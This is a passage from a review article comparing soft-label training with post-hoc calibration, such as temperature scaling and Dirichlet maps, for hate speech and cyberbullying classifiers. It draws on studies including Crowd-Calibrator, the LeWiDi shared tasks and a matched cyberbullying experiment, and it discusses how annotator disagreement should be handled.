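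Some of this small gain may come from how the researchers chose the final version of each classifier. With majority labels, they kept the version with the best macro F1 on validation data, whereas with soft labels they kept the one whose predictions were closest to the votes. A classifier can become more overconfident late in training without losing F1, so selecting by F1 is less likely to yield a well-calibrated version.

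The plots of confidence on disputed comments are less encouraging for soft labels. The majority-trained classifier was usually very confident, whether or not annotators agreed or its answer was correct. Training on soft labels made confidence vary more. On unanimous comments, wrong answers tended to have lower confidence than correct ones. On disputed comments, however, confidence often remained high and differed less between right and wrong answers. A classifier can thus be underconfident on average and still too confident about many disputed comments. Khurana and colleagues suspect that three to five votes per comment are too few for the classifier to learn the difference.

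### Abstaining when the crowd disagrees

This disappointing result led to Crowd-Calibrator, which uses annotators' judgments to decide when a classifier should abstain. A platform could then send a moderator the comments that the classifier declines to label.

Crowd-Calibrator starts with RoBERTa-large trained on majority labels. It also uses a small network for each of 24 annotators to predict how that person would label a new comment. These annotators came from two other hate speech datasets, in which each had labelled more than 2,000 comments. The system combines the networks' predictions into one distribution, for example by averaging the probabilities, and measures how far RoBERTa's prediction is from it. If RoBERTa gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 and the combined distribution gives it 0.50, the distance is large and the system abstains.

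A comment on which both distributions are evenly split would pass a test based on distance alone, because the distance between them is zero. The best versions therefore add the entropy of RoBERTa's prediction to the distance, so the total is higher when the prediction is uncertain.

The simplest alternative is to abstain whenever the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. Khurana and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 test comments, again using majority labels as the outcome. Coverage is the share of comments a system can classify while keeping the stated accuracy. The last column averages the Brier score over all levels of coverage, and lower scores are better.

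| Method | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Brier score over all coverage levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, confidence threshold | 69% | 48% | 0.059 |
| Majority labels with temperature scaling, confidence threshold | 69% | 48% | 0.057 |
| Soft labels, confidence threshold | 68% | 32% | 0.069 |
| Crowd-Calibrator (average annotator confidence) | 70% | 46% | 0.061 |

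The soft-trained classifier did worst when high accuracy was required. At 95% accuracy, it could decide only a third of the comments, while the majority-trained classifier could decide almost half. The soft-trained classifier's confidence was evidently a poorer guide to which of its answers were correct. Softmax labels may be partly responsible, since they do not distinguish a single vote from a two-to-one vote. Temperature scaling improved the Brier score but left coverage almost unchanged, because with two labels it does not change how the comments rank by confidence.

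Crowd-Calibrator roughly matched the simple threshold on these comments and did better on three unfamiliar hate speech datasets. The probability that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.62 on the Davidson tweets, from 0.65 to 0.66 on the Founta tweets and from 0.56 to as much as 0.83 on HateCheck, a collection of test cases written to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The higher figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the group of simulated annotators that worked best on that dataset.

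The method also worked well on language inference, where the researchers had 100 votes per example and could train a single network to predict the vote shares. At 80% accuracy, coverage rose from 62% to 76%, though on only 312 test examples. Both results suggest that annotators' disagreement is useful information. But the classifier inside Crowd-Calibrator trains on majority labels, so the results do not show that a hate speech classifier should train on soft labels.

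### Asking annotators how sure they are

Small panels are less of a problem if each annotator provides more than a vote. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used two datasets, neither about hate speech, in which annotators had also rated their own confidence. One has 3,221 tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, labelled by stance, and the other has 1,480 articles debunking Covid-19 disinformation, labelled by topic.

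The researchers trained a large BERT model and measured its ECE against majority labels. The test sets contained only examples with confident labels and, where there were several annotators, full agreement.

| Training labels | ECE, vaccine tweets | ECE, debunking articles |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| Soft labels from votes | 0.171 | 0.160 |
| Hard labels weighted by annotators' confidence | 0.198 | 0.190 |
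| The same hard labels with label smoothing | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| Soft labels from votes and confidence | 0.107 | 0.096 |

Soft labels improved calibration in every comparison with unsmoothed hard labels, and macro F1 rose slightly. But even the labels based only on votes include some smoothing. Each vote gives the chosen class a probability of 0.7 and spreads the remaining 0.3 across the other classes, so a comment gets a soft target even when all its annotators agree.

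On the debunking articles, label smoothing matched the ECE of the best soft labels without using any information about which articles were difficult. Soft labels gave a higher macro F1, at 71.1 against 68.8. There was no temperature-scaled baseline, and the test sets contain too little disagreement to show whether the classifier became less certain about the examples that people dispute.

### Hate speech classifiers trained on vote distributions

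Other hate speech studies mostly compare predictions with the votes. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, trained BERT on tweets that five annotators had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The model's cross-entropy against the vote shares was 0.76, compared with 1.10 for a classifier that gives every label a probability of one third.

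They did not calculate the same figure for a majority-trained BERT, although it also produces probabilities. Instead, they showed survey participants both classifiers' predictions for ten texts per dataset and asked which were more reasonable. Participants preferred the soft-trained classifier's predictions. This is some evidence that its probabilities look sensible to people, but it does not measure their calibration. They also did not test temperature scaling.

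Two other studies allow a numerical comparison. In *DisaggregHate It Corpus* (2023), Madeddu, Frenda and colleagues trained an Italian BERT model on 1,100 tweets about immigration, with one to 13 votes each. They tested it on similar tweets and on two new topics: political and religious hate, and hate against LGBTQ+ people. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses HateXplain and a Portuguese dataset to compare Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) and Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), two methods that also learn from the words annotators highlighted. Lower values are better throughout the table. Where a study tried several kinds of soft label or loss, the last column gives the range.

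| Test data | Scored against | Metric | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, immigration | Softmax of votes | Cross-entropy | 1.084 | 0.588 |
| Italian, politics and religion | Hard labels | Cross-entropy | 0.814 | 0.662–0.668 |
| Italian, anti-LGBTQ+ | Hard labels | Cross-entropy | 0.851 | 0.674–0.678 |
| HateXplain, SRA | Vote shares | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.180 | 0.118–0.120 |
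| HateXplain, MRP | Vote shares | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Portuguese, SRA | Vote shares | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.061 | 0.048–0.049 |
| Portuguese, MRP | Vote shares | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.056 | 0.064–0.066 |

The Italian results seem to clearly favor soft labels, including on new topics and hard labels, but they need to be compared with a simple baseline, a classifier that gives every tweet the same score. About 38% of the tweets about politics and religion are hateful, so a constant score of 0.38 would give a cross-entropy of 0.665. On the anti-LGBTQ+ test set, where 40% of the tweets are hateful, a constant score of 0.40 would give 0.674.

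The soft-trained classifiers did about as well as these constants, while the majority-trained one did much worse. Soft labels apparently prevented severe overconfidence on unfamiliar topics without giving the classifier much useful information about individual tweets. Madeddu and colleagues also changed the loss from cross-entropy to squared error when they switched to soft labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The study has no temperature-scaled baseline, which would have been especially informative here.

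In *Disagreeing Rationales*, soft labels brought SRA's predictions closer to the annotators' votes in both languages but moved MRP's further away, even though the metric should favour soft labels. The comparison gives only weak evidence for either side because it used one random seed, changed the format of the highlighted words along with the labels, and had no temperature-scaled baseline.

### The LeWiDi shared tasks

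Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict how annotators voted. The 2023 edition is the most relevant, since all four datasets concern hate speech, misogyny or other abuse. Thirty teams submitted predictions, which Leonardelli and colleagues ranked by cross-entropy against vote shares. They reported F1 against majority labels only as additional information.

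The best cross-entropy was 0.185 on abusive conversations with chatbots, 0.235 on the Brexit tweets, 0.469 on Arabic tweets that might be sexist and 0.472 on English tweets that might be offensive. These differences partly reflect how much the annotators disagreed, because no classifier can score below the entropy of the votes. Annotators agreed fully on 86% of the conversations but only 42% of the English tweets. If the test set resembles the full dataset, the lowest possible score on the English tweets is about 0.34, so the best entry was roughly 0.13 above it.

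The leaderboard compares whole systems, which differ in much more than their training labels. Its official baseline always predicts the most common class, and it has no temperature-scaled baseline. The results therefore show how closely a classifier can match the votes, but not how much soft-label training contributes to that match.

Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, compared training BERT directly on soft labels with training a separate BERT for each annotator and averaging the predictions. Cross-entropy fell from 0.309 with direct training to 0.169 with averaging on the Brexit tweets, and from 0.575 to 0.268 on the Arabic tweets. They suggest that individual annotators' habits are easier to learn than the average of several people's opinions. Training a model for each annotator requires the same few annotators throughout, which most large hate speech datasets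 lack.

The size of the advantage is doubtful, though. At least one of the six annotators dissented on 31% of the Brexit tweets, and even a five-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.45, so cross-entropy against the vote shares should be no lower than about 0.14. Yet a version of the averaged models that also used annotators' other labels scored 0.083. Either the test tweets were much less disputed than the rest or the calculation differs from the usual one. The scores are also, again, without temperature scaling.

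The 2025 edition moved away from abusive language to four tasks on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and language inference (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams took part, and at least two predicted individual annotators' labels first and derived the soft labels from those, much as Shahriar and Solorio had done.

The organisers also replaced cross-entropy with distances between the predicted and actual vote distributions. For irony and language inference they chose the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences. It is easy to interpret but does not reliably reward calibrated scores. The earlier comparison of losses used ten indistinguishable comments, three unanimously labelled hateful and seven unanimously labelled not hateful. Scoring them all 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but gives an average absolute error of 0.42 per label,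 while scoring them all zero gives an error of only 0.30. The metric therefore favours a classifier that never flags anything.

Average scores also don't show whether soft labels reduce confidence on the right comments. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines this for sexism in several Arabic dialects by comparing predictions with annotators' votes. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the classifiers marked more comments as contested than the annotators had. The classifiers beat a simple word-frequency model by only 0.01 to 0.08 in AUC at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones. Lowering confidence across all comments would produce much the same pattern.

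## The case for calibrating a majority-trained model instead

Critics of soft-label training accept that classifiers trained on majority labels tend to be overconfident, but they regard this as an ordinary fault of neural networks that a developer can correct after training. Soft labels improve calibration largely by making a classifier less confident, and temperature scaling does the same in seconds. If the critics are right, developers could get most of the improvement credited to annotators' disagreement without any record of how the annotators disagreed.

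Networks become overconfident even when nobody disputes the labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can only reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's image experiments, test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while log loss on the same test images rose, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it chose the right label more often.

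Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide a classifier's expected loss into two parts. If f is the classifier and g is any function that adjusts its scores, then

Loss(f) = [Loss(f) − min Loss(g∘f)] + min Loss(g∘f)

where the minimum is over all possible functions g. The part in brackets is the calibration error, which the best adjustment would remove. The rest is the refinement error, which depends on how well the scores separate the classes and which no adjustment can reduce. Much of the dispute over soft labels comes down to which of the two errors they reduce.

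### Temperature scaling

To apply temperature scaling, the developer leaves the trained classifier as it is, runs it on held-out comments and saves the logits. A search then finds the temperature *T* that gives the lowest log loss on those comments when the probabilities are

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, which makes the best temperature easy to find. The search fails only if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out comments, because the best temperature is then zero, which would make every prediction completely certain.

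Guo and colleagues found that this usually works well. It reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a set of images with 100 classes, and another's from 6.6% to 1.8% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. It did not help on a set of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%.

For example, classifier B's log loss on the ten example comments is lowest at a temperature (T) of 2.6. A real test would use different comments to find the temperature. With two labels, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/T. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and 99 to the power 1/2.6 is about 5.9, so the new odds are about 5.9 to 1 and the new score is 0.85.

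| Measure | Classifier B | Classifier B, T = 2.6 | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on comment 3 (wrongly flagged) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Score on comment 4 (missed) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Log loss | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the AUC, or the accuracy and recall at a threshold of 0.5. It divides both logits by the same positive number, so the larger one stays larger. With two labels, the score is above 0.5 exactly when the "hateful" logit is the larger one, so every decision at that threshold stays the same. The score also still rises with the difference between the logits, so the comments keep their order, which is all the AUC depends on.

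Scaling can change decisions at other thresholds. At Talk's default threshold of 0.8, classifier B flags comment 3 before scaling but not after. Lowering the threshold to 0.63 would restore the original decisions. With three or more labels, scaling never changes a comment's most probable label, but it can change how comments rank by their probability of "hateful". Suppose one comment has probabilities of 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23 for "hateful", "offensive" and "normal", and another has 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the first comment's probability of "hateful" falls to 0.43 and the second's to 0.46, so the second comment now ranks higher.

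Even after scaling, classifier B has a higher log loss than classifier A. Classifier A is least confident on the two comments it gets wrong, while temperature scaling moves all of classifier B's scores towards 0.5 by the same rule. Scaling also raised classifier B's average score from 0.31 to 0.36, although only three in ten comments are hateful. This risk is greater when hate speech is rare, because moving many low scores towards 0.5 makes hateful comments look more common than they are. Platt scaling, an older method for two labels, avoids this by adding a second fitted number that shifts all the logits up or down.

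### Dirichlet calibration maps

A single temperature treats every label alike. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, show that this can leave errors in individual classes. After temperature scaling, an image classifier's confidence in its top choice was close to its accuracy, yet it still systematically overestimated some classes and underestimated others. Their alternative, Dirichlet calibration, takes the logarithm of each probability, combines the logarithms linearly and applies softmax again:

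q = softmax(W log p + b)

For three labels, W is a 3 × 3 matrix and b has three entries, so there are 12 numbers to fit. If W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero, the map leaves the probabilities unchanged. Replacing the ones with 1/T gives temperature scaling. The entries of b raise or lower each label across all examples, and the off-diagonal entries of W let the adjustment to one label depend on the original probability of another.

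Suppose a classifier gives a comment probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for "mild", "moderate" and "severe" bullying. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. If annotators who disagree with "mild" nearly always choose "moderate", the probability for "severe" is now too high. Keeping the temperature at 2 but setting the class biases b to 0, 0.3 and −1 gives 0.69, 0.28 and 0.04.

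A Dirichlet map's additional freedom means that it can change predicted labels, and therefore accuracy and recall. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only map of this linear kind that never changes them. With two labels, a Dirichlet map usually preserves the order of the comments, and therefore the AUC, but it can move their scores across 0.5. Maps with more parameters can also overfit. A similar linear map made calibration worse on several of Guo and colleagues' 100-class tests, which is why Kull and colleagues add a penalty on b and on the off-diagonal entries of W. Overfitting is a much smaller concern with three labels and thousands of comments.

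Either map can be fitted to majority labels or vote shares. Fitting it to vote shares also uses information about disagreement, but without retraining the classifier.

### A matched comparison on cyberbullying

The most thorough test of this argument on abusive language is *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, by Bisharat, Skees and colleagues. Five crowdworkers rated each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The main experiment uses 9,553 comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying and where one severity level received more votes than any other. The researchers dropped any "not cyberbullying" votes and calculated vote shares over the other three levels. The model therefore grades comments already known to be abusive, which is a different task from finding rare hate speech among ordinary comments.

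Annotators disagreed far more here than in the datasets introduced earlier. All five gave the same severity rating to only 4.1% of the comments, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19.

The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on each comment together with the five comments before it. They trained one version on vote shares and a "matched twin", with the same design, data and training settings, on majority labels. They evaluated both with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and kept all comments on the same Instagram post in the same tenth.

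The table shows results for the twin first, then for each step in improving it. Both metrics compare the model's predictions with the vote shares. The Brier score here sums the squared differences over all three labels, so it isn't comparable with the earlier two-label figures.

| Classifier | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Share of possible Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-trained twin | 0.294 | 1.244 | 0% |
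| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 0.836 | 50% |
| With a map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 0.798 | 58% |
| With a Dirichlet map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 0.764 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, with the same kind of map | 0.137 | 0.755 | 70% |
| Sampling-noise floor | 0.069 | – | 100% |

Temperature scaling alone accounts for 71% of the total fall in the Brier score, while retraining on vote shares accounts for about 4%. The majority-trained model trailed the vote-trained classifier by 0.139 before either was calibrated and by only 0.007 once both were.

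The floor exists because five votes are only a sample of what people think. Even a classifier that knew exactly how the whole population would divide could not predict which five people happened to vote. If πₖ is the share of the population that would choose label *k*, the expected Brier score of this perfect classifier on *n* votes is

(1 − Σₖ πₖ²) / n

For a comment that splits people 60–40, this floor is 0.096 with five votes. Bisharat and colleagues used the observed vote shares in place of πₖ and got an average of 0.069. This is probably too low, because small panels look more unanimous than the population they come from. The standard correction, dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, raises the floor to about 0.086. Temperature scaling would then achieve 54% of the possible improvement, and all the steps together would achieve 76%. The order of the steps stays the same.

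The researchers also tested a much cruder method, which ignored the twin's confidence and predicted the average vote shares of comments given the same label. This lookup table had a Brier score of 0.154, about the same as the vote-trained classifier before calibration (0.155). When annotators are this divided, a classifier can apparently get most of the available improvement by learning the typical vote split for each severity level, without identifying which comments are unusually contentious.

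Calibration also improved the predictions of a general-purpose language model. Qwen3.6-27B, given only the annotators' instructions and the comments, had a Brier score of 0.342. A 12-number map fitted to vote shares reduced this to 0.149.

### Softer labels that ignore the votes

If soft labels help only by making the targets less extreme, then softening the majority label by a fixed rule should work too. Bisharat and colleagues tested two such rules, label smoothing with an ε of 0.1 and SORD, which gives more probability to severity levels closer to the majority label. For a majority label *y*, SORD sets the target for level *k* proportional to exp(−|k − y|). A comment with a "mild" majority gets a target of about 0.67 for mild, 0.24 for moderate and 0.09 for severe, regardless of how the annotators' votes were split.

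| Training labels | Brier score before calibration | Brier score after calibration | Macro F1 before calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.294 | 0.144 | 0.685 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 | 0.690 |
| SORD | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.695 |
| Vote shares | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.696 |
| Vote shares, simpler output layer | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.696 |

Label smoothing helped little, probably because it still gave the majority label a probability above 0.9 in a dataset where annotators rarely agreed. Before calibration, SORD achieved 91% of the improvement that vote shares did, although it used no information about individual comments beyond the majority label. After calibration, label smoothing and SORD performed about as well as ordinary majority training, while both vote-trained classifiers kept a small lead, so part of that lead must come from the votes.

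### Replications on irony and abuse of chatbots

The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets. EPIC labels short texts as ironic or not, and ConvAbuse grades abuse of chatbots on five levels. The table gives the share of the possible improvement in the Brier score, with a separate noise floor for each dataset.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to vote shares | Training on vote shares, then calibration |
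|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram cyberbullying | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

On all three datasets, temperature scaling provided most of the improvement that any method achieved. On ConvAbuse, no method came close to the floor, and the Dirichlet map did worse than a single temperature, possibly because a map for five labels has 30 parameters to fit. The benefit of correcting overconfidence seems to hold across datasets, but the Dirichlet map's advantage may be specific to the Instagram data.

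None of these datasets tests the detection of rare hate speech. The closest comparison is Khurana and colleagues' abstention test on hate speech. In that test, the temperature-scaled majority classifier had a better Brier score than the soft-trained one, but the score was measured against majority labels.

### Fitting the map with one vote per comment

A map fitted to vote shares needs only one vote per comment. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted theirs to a single vote for each comment, the Brier score was 0.146, the same as with all five votes in that test. This follows from the earlier result about training on randomly chosen votes. Sampling noise matters much less for a map than for a whole network, because thousands of comments determine only 12 numbers.

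Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found the same with temperature scaling on images that had about 51 votes each. The expected calibration error, measured against randomly drawn votes, was 1.53% when they calibrated with one vote per image and 1.51% when they used the full vote shares.

This makes calibration cheap, provided the single label is one person's vote. A platform that has stored only majority labels cannot recover the individual votes. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a temperature fitted to majority labels tends to be too low for predicting votes. Researchers have fitted temperatures to vote distributions since at least *Distributed NLI* (2021), a study of language inference.

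Temperature scaling can improve a classifier's calibration while moving its predictions further from the annotators' votes. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), scaling reduced the ECE of one soft-trained classifier from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions and the votes from 0.490 to 0.528. For two simpler soft-trained classifiers, scaling brought the predictions closer to the votes.

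### Unanimous and severe comments

Training on vote shares can make a classifier too cautious when annotators agree. In the cyberbullying experiment, Brier scores were worse on unanimous comments (0.32 to 0.34) than on comments with a three-to-two vote (0.06 to 0.07). A classifier would score 0.32 to 0.34 if it gave the unanimous label a probability of only 0.52 to 0.60. The vote-trained classifier still did better than its majority-trained counterpart on every voting pattern. Unanimous comments were rare in this experiment, but they make up about half of HateXplain, where such caution would affect many more predictions.

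The benefit also did not extend to the 487 comments with a "severe" majority label, the ones a platform would most want to catch, and neither method had a convincing advantage on them. After calibration, the majority-trained classifier's Brier score on these comments was about 0.006 lower, and it did better in six of the ten folds. Before calibration, the vote-trained classifier had a slightly higher F1 for the severe class (0.675 against 0.663) but led in only four folds.

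After calibration, the twin labeled 4.4% of comments "severe" and the vote-trained classifier labeled 3.5%. Both predicted the label too rarely, since 5.1% of the comments were severe by majority label, and the vote-trained classifier fell further short. The researchers nevertheless describe the twin as over-flagging. Annotators were also unusually far apart on the severe comments. When most of them chose "severe", 27% of the dissenting votes were for "mild".

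### Sending comments to moderators

A platform could use Crowd-Calibrator to leave uncertain comments to moderators, which researchers call deferral. Better uncertainty estimates would help with deferral if they identified the comments that divide annotators, but the classifiers in this study could barely do so. Bisharat and colleagues called a comment contested if no severity level received at least four of the five votes. When they used the entropy of a classifier's prediction to distinguish contested comments from clear ones, the AUC was 0.54, where chance is 0.5.

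Calibration raised the rank correlation between the vote-trained classifier's confidence measure and annotators' disagreement only from 0.12 to 0.14. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because five votes give a noisy estimate of disagreement, which lowers any such correlation.

The researchers then asked whether perfect knowledge of the disagreement would help. They sent 30% of the comments to hypothetical moderators and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest, again using majority labels.

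| How the comments were chosen | Accuracy on the remaining 70% |
|---|---|
| Lowest classifier confidence | 0.770 |
| Highest disagreement among the actual votes | 0.750 |
| Both combined | 0.772 |

Knowing the actual votes did not significantly improve on the classifier's own confidence. Contested comments had 1.9 times the error rate of clear ones, but about three quarters of all comments were contested, so the contested label did little to locate the errors. When half of the comments went to moderators, the combined ranking did better, at 0.828 against 0.797. Some of that gain is artificial, because removing the most disputed comments leaves a test set with more reliable majority labels.

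Bisharat and colleagues recommend using confidence to choose which comments a moderator sees, and then showing the moderator the predicted vote shares. A comment that three of five people would call moderate and two would call severe may deserve different treatment from one that everyone would call moderate. They did not test whether seeing the predicted vote shares improves moderators' decisions.

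### Men's and women's votes

EPIC records annotators' gender but the Instagram data does not, so the researchers used the irony task to compare how well each method predicted men's and women's votes. Men called 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but the two groups' majority labels differed on 26% of the texts.

| Classifier | Brier score, men's votes | Brier score, women's votes |
|---|---|---|
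| Majority-trained | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Majority-trained, calibrated on vote shares | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Calibration provided most of the improvement for both groups, and training on vote shares added a small but statistically significant amount. Neither closed the gap between the groups. The classifier gives one prediction per text, so it cannot match both groups where they disagree. Some of the gap may also reflect sampling noise, if women's votes were fewer or more divided. Irony detection is a low-stakes task, and the result may not hold for groups who are targets of hate speech.

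### The remaining benefit of training on vote shares

Defenders of soft labels can reply that the vote-trained classifier's remaining advantage in the cyberbullying experiment, though small, was consistent. The researchers retrained both classifiers with five random seeds, and the vote-trained one had a lower Brier score after calibration every time, by 0.009 on average. It also did better when they held out one vote per comment from training and calibration and tested against that vote. Its macro F1 was higher with every seed too, by 0.017 on average. Temperature scaling could not have produced that gain, because it never changes the predicted label.

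The uncalibrated results also matter to anyone who uses a classifier's scores as they are. Without calibration, training on vote shares gave a Brier score of 0.155, against 0.294 for majority labels, so developers have less to correct afterwards. But the size of that difference probably depends on the training schedule. Every classifier trained for eight passes over the data, and majority-trained networks often become more overconfident in later passes.

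Temperature scaling helps a majority-trained classifier less when the classifier is less overconfident to begin with. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained DeBERTa-v3 on language inference examples with 100 votes each and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The best temperature for the majority-trained classifier was only about 1.05. Scaling reduced its Brier score against the vote shares from 0.118 to 0.113, while training on vote shares gave 0.079.

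Kohli also measured the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes. It was 0.49 for majority labels, with or without temperature scaling, between 0.45 and 0.49 for five strengths of label smoothing, and 0.64 for vote shares. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021), an earlier language inference study, found that temperature scaling could match the average uncertainty of human annotators but left the classifier "not being confident on any examples".

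These results don't fully contradict the case for calibration. Kohli split the Brier scores into calibration error and resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate examples with different vote shares. Compared with training on majority labels, training on vote shares reduced calibration error by 0.028 and improved resolution by 0.011. Roughly 70% of the advantage therefore came from lower calibration error, which a flexible enough calibration map might also have achieved, although Kohli did not try a Dirichlet map. The improvement in resolution is harder to obtain after training, but Kohli had 100 votes per example, while most hate speech datasets have only a few.

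## The case that the vote share is the wrong target

Researchers who debate soft labels and later calibration mostly assume that a classifier should predict how annotators vote. Some researchers object that a platform with a written policy needs one correct answer per comment, and should reduce disagreement by writing clearer rules. Others want to keep the disagreement but argue that an average doesn't show who disagrees, so a classifier should predict the votes of individual people or groups.

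### One policy, one answer

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own opinion, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written definition, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company moderates by its own rules, so it needs prescriptive labels. In this scheme, soft labels are for descriptive data. When prescriptive annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the project's organisers should fix the problem.

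To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
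| Apply the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement, and annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own views. Detailed guidelines increased agreement substantially. Agreement of 73.9% is roughly what would result if every tweet split the 20 annotators 17 to 3, while 93.7% is higher than if every tweet split them 19 to 1. At 93.7% agreement, vote shares and majority labels are nearly identical, so the choice between them matters little.

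If the policy has one right answer, the vote share is also the wrong target for the few disputes that remain. Suppose that all the disagreement under the detailed guidelines came from independent mistakes, with the same error rate *e* for every annotator and tweet. Two annotators then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so agreement of 93.7% implies an error rate of about 3%. If half of all tweets break the rules, a tweet that two of three annotators label hateful has a 97% chance of breaking them, because one mistake is much more likely than two, and a soft label of 0.67 is far too low.

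In practice, disagreement concentrates on borderline comments. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that even trained native speakers applying Twitter's own policy agreed only moderately at the boundary between hate and other content, and agreed most on the more extreme forms of hate. The annotators labeled 540,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet.

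*What Majority Labels Hide* gives a better idea of how much annotators still disagree when they have careful instructions. Its annotators worked from guidelines that described eight types of sexism and five types of harmless comment about women, with pairs of similar examples. They labelled at least 95% of the hidden test comments correctly, and when a comment reappeared in a later batch, they gave it the same label 93.4% of the time.

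The three annotators for each dialect still split on 34.1% of the comments, so two of them picked at random disagreed 23% of the time. That is more than three times as often as one annotator disagreed with their own earlier label. If random slips were the only cause, the two rates would be about equal. In the Moroccan group, one annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. However, the comparison with earlier labels used only 96 repeated comments, and some annotators may have remembered their answers.

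Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Someone also has to choose the view that the guidelines encode, and may ignore the people hate speech targets. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see that choice and challenge it.

They object mainly to datasets that neither encourage nor suppress personal opinions. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and considers a single label appropriate only for prescriptive guidelines. In a dataset with unclear instructions, a vote share mixes opinions and mistakes in unknown proportions, so soft-label training would not solve the problem either.

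### Two comments with the same vote share

An average can also hide a conflict between groups. Suppose a platform's users are split equally between groups A and B. Everyone in group A finds comment 1 hateful, and nobody in group B does. Comment 2 is so ambiguous that each person is equally likely to vote either way. The last column shows the expected share of "hateful" votes from a panel with eight members of group A and four of group B.

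| Comment | Group A | Group B | Overall vote share | Panel of 8 A and 4 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the groups hold opposite views | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2: everyone is uncertain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Let rᵢ be the probability that person *i* votes "hateful" and *r* the average over all users. The variance of one randomly chosen person's vote has two parts:

r(1 − r) = Var(rᵢ) + E[rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)]

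The total is 0.25 for both comments. For comment 1, all of it comes from Var(rᵢ), the differences between people, and for comment 2 it all comes from the other term, each person's own uncertainty. Randomly chosen panels produce the same pattern of votes on both comments, so more votes would not tell them apart. A researcher would have to record which group each annotator belongs to, or ask the same people twice. Annotators asked twice would repeat their votes on comment 1 but change them half the time on comment 2.

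If a comment insults a group, a platform may have good reason to remove it even if half of the platform's users see no problem. The tweets about Brexit included such cases, where the Muslim immigrant annotators voted one way and the control group voted the other. On the irony dataset EPIC, a single prediction also could not fit both men's and women's votes where they differed.

### Predicting individual annotators

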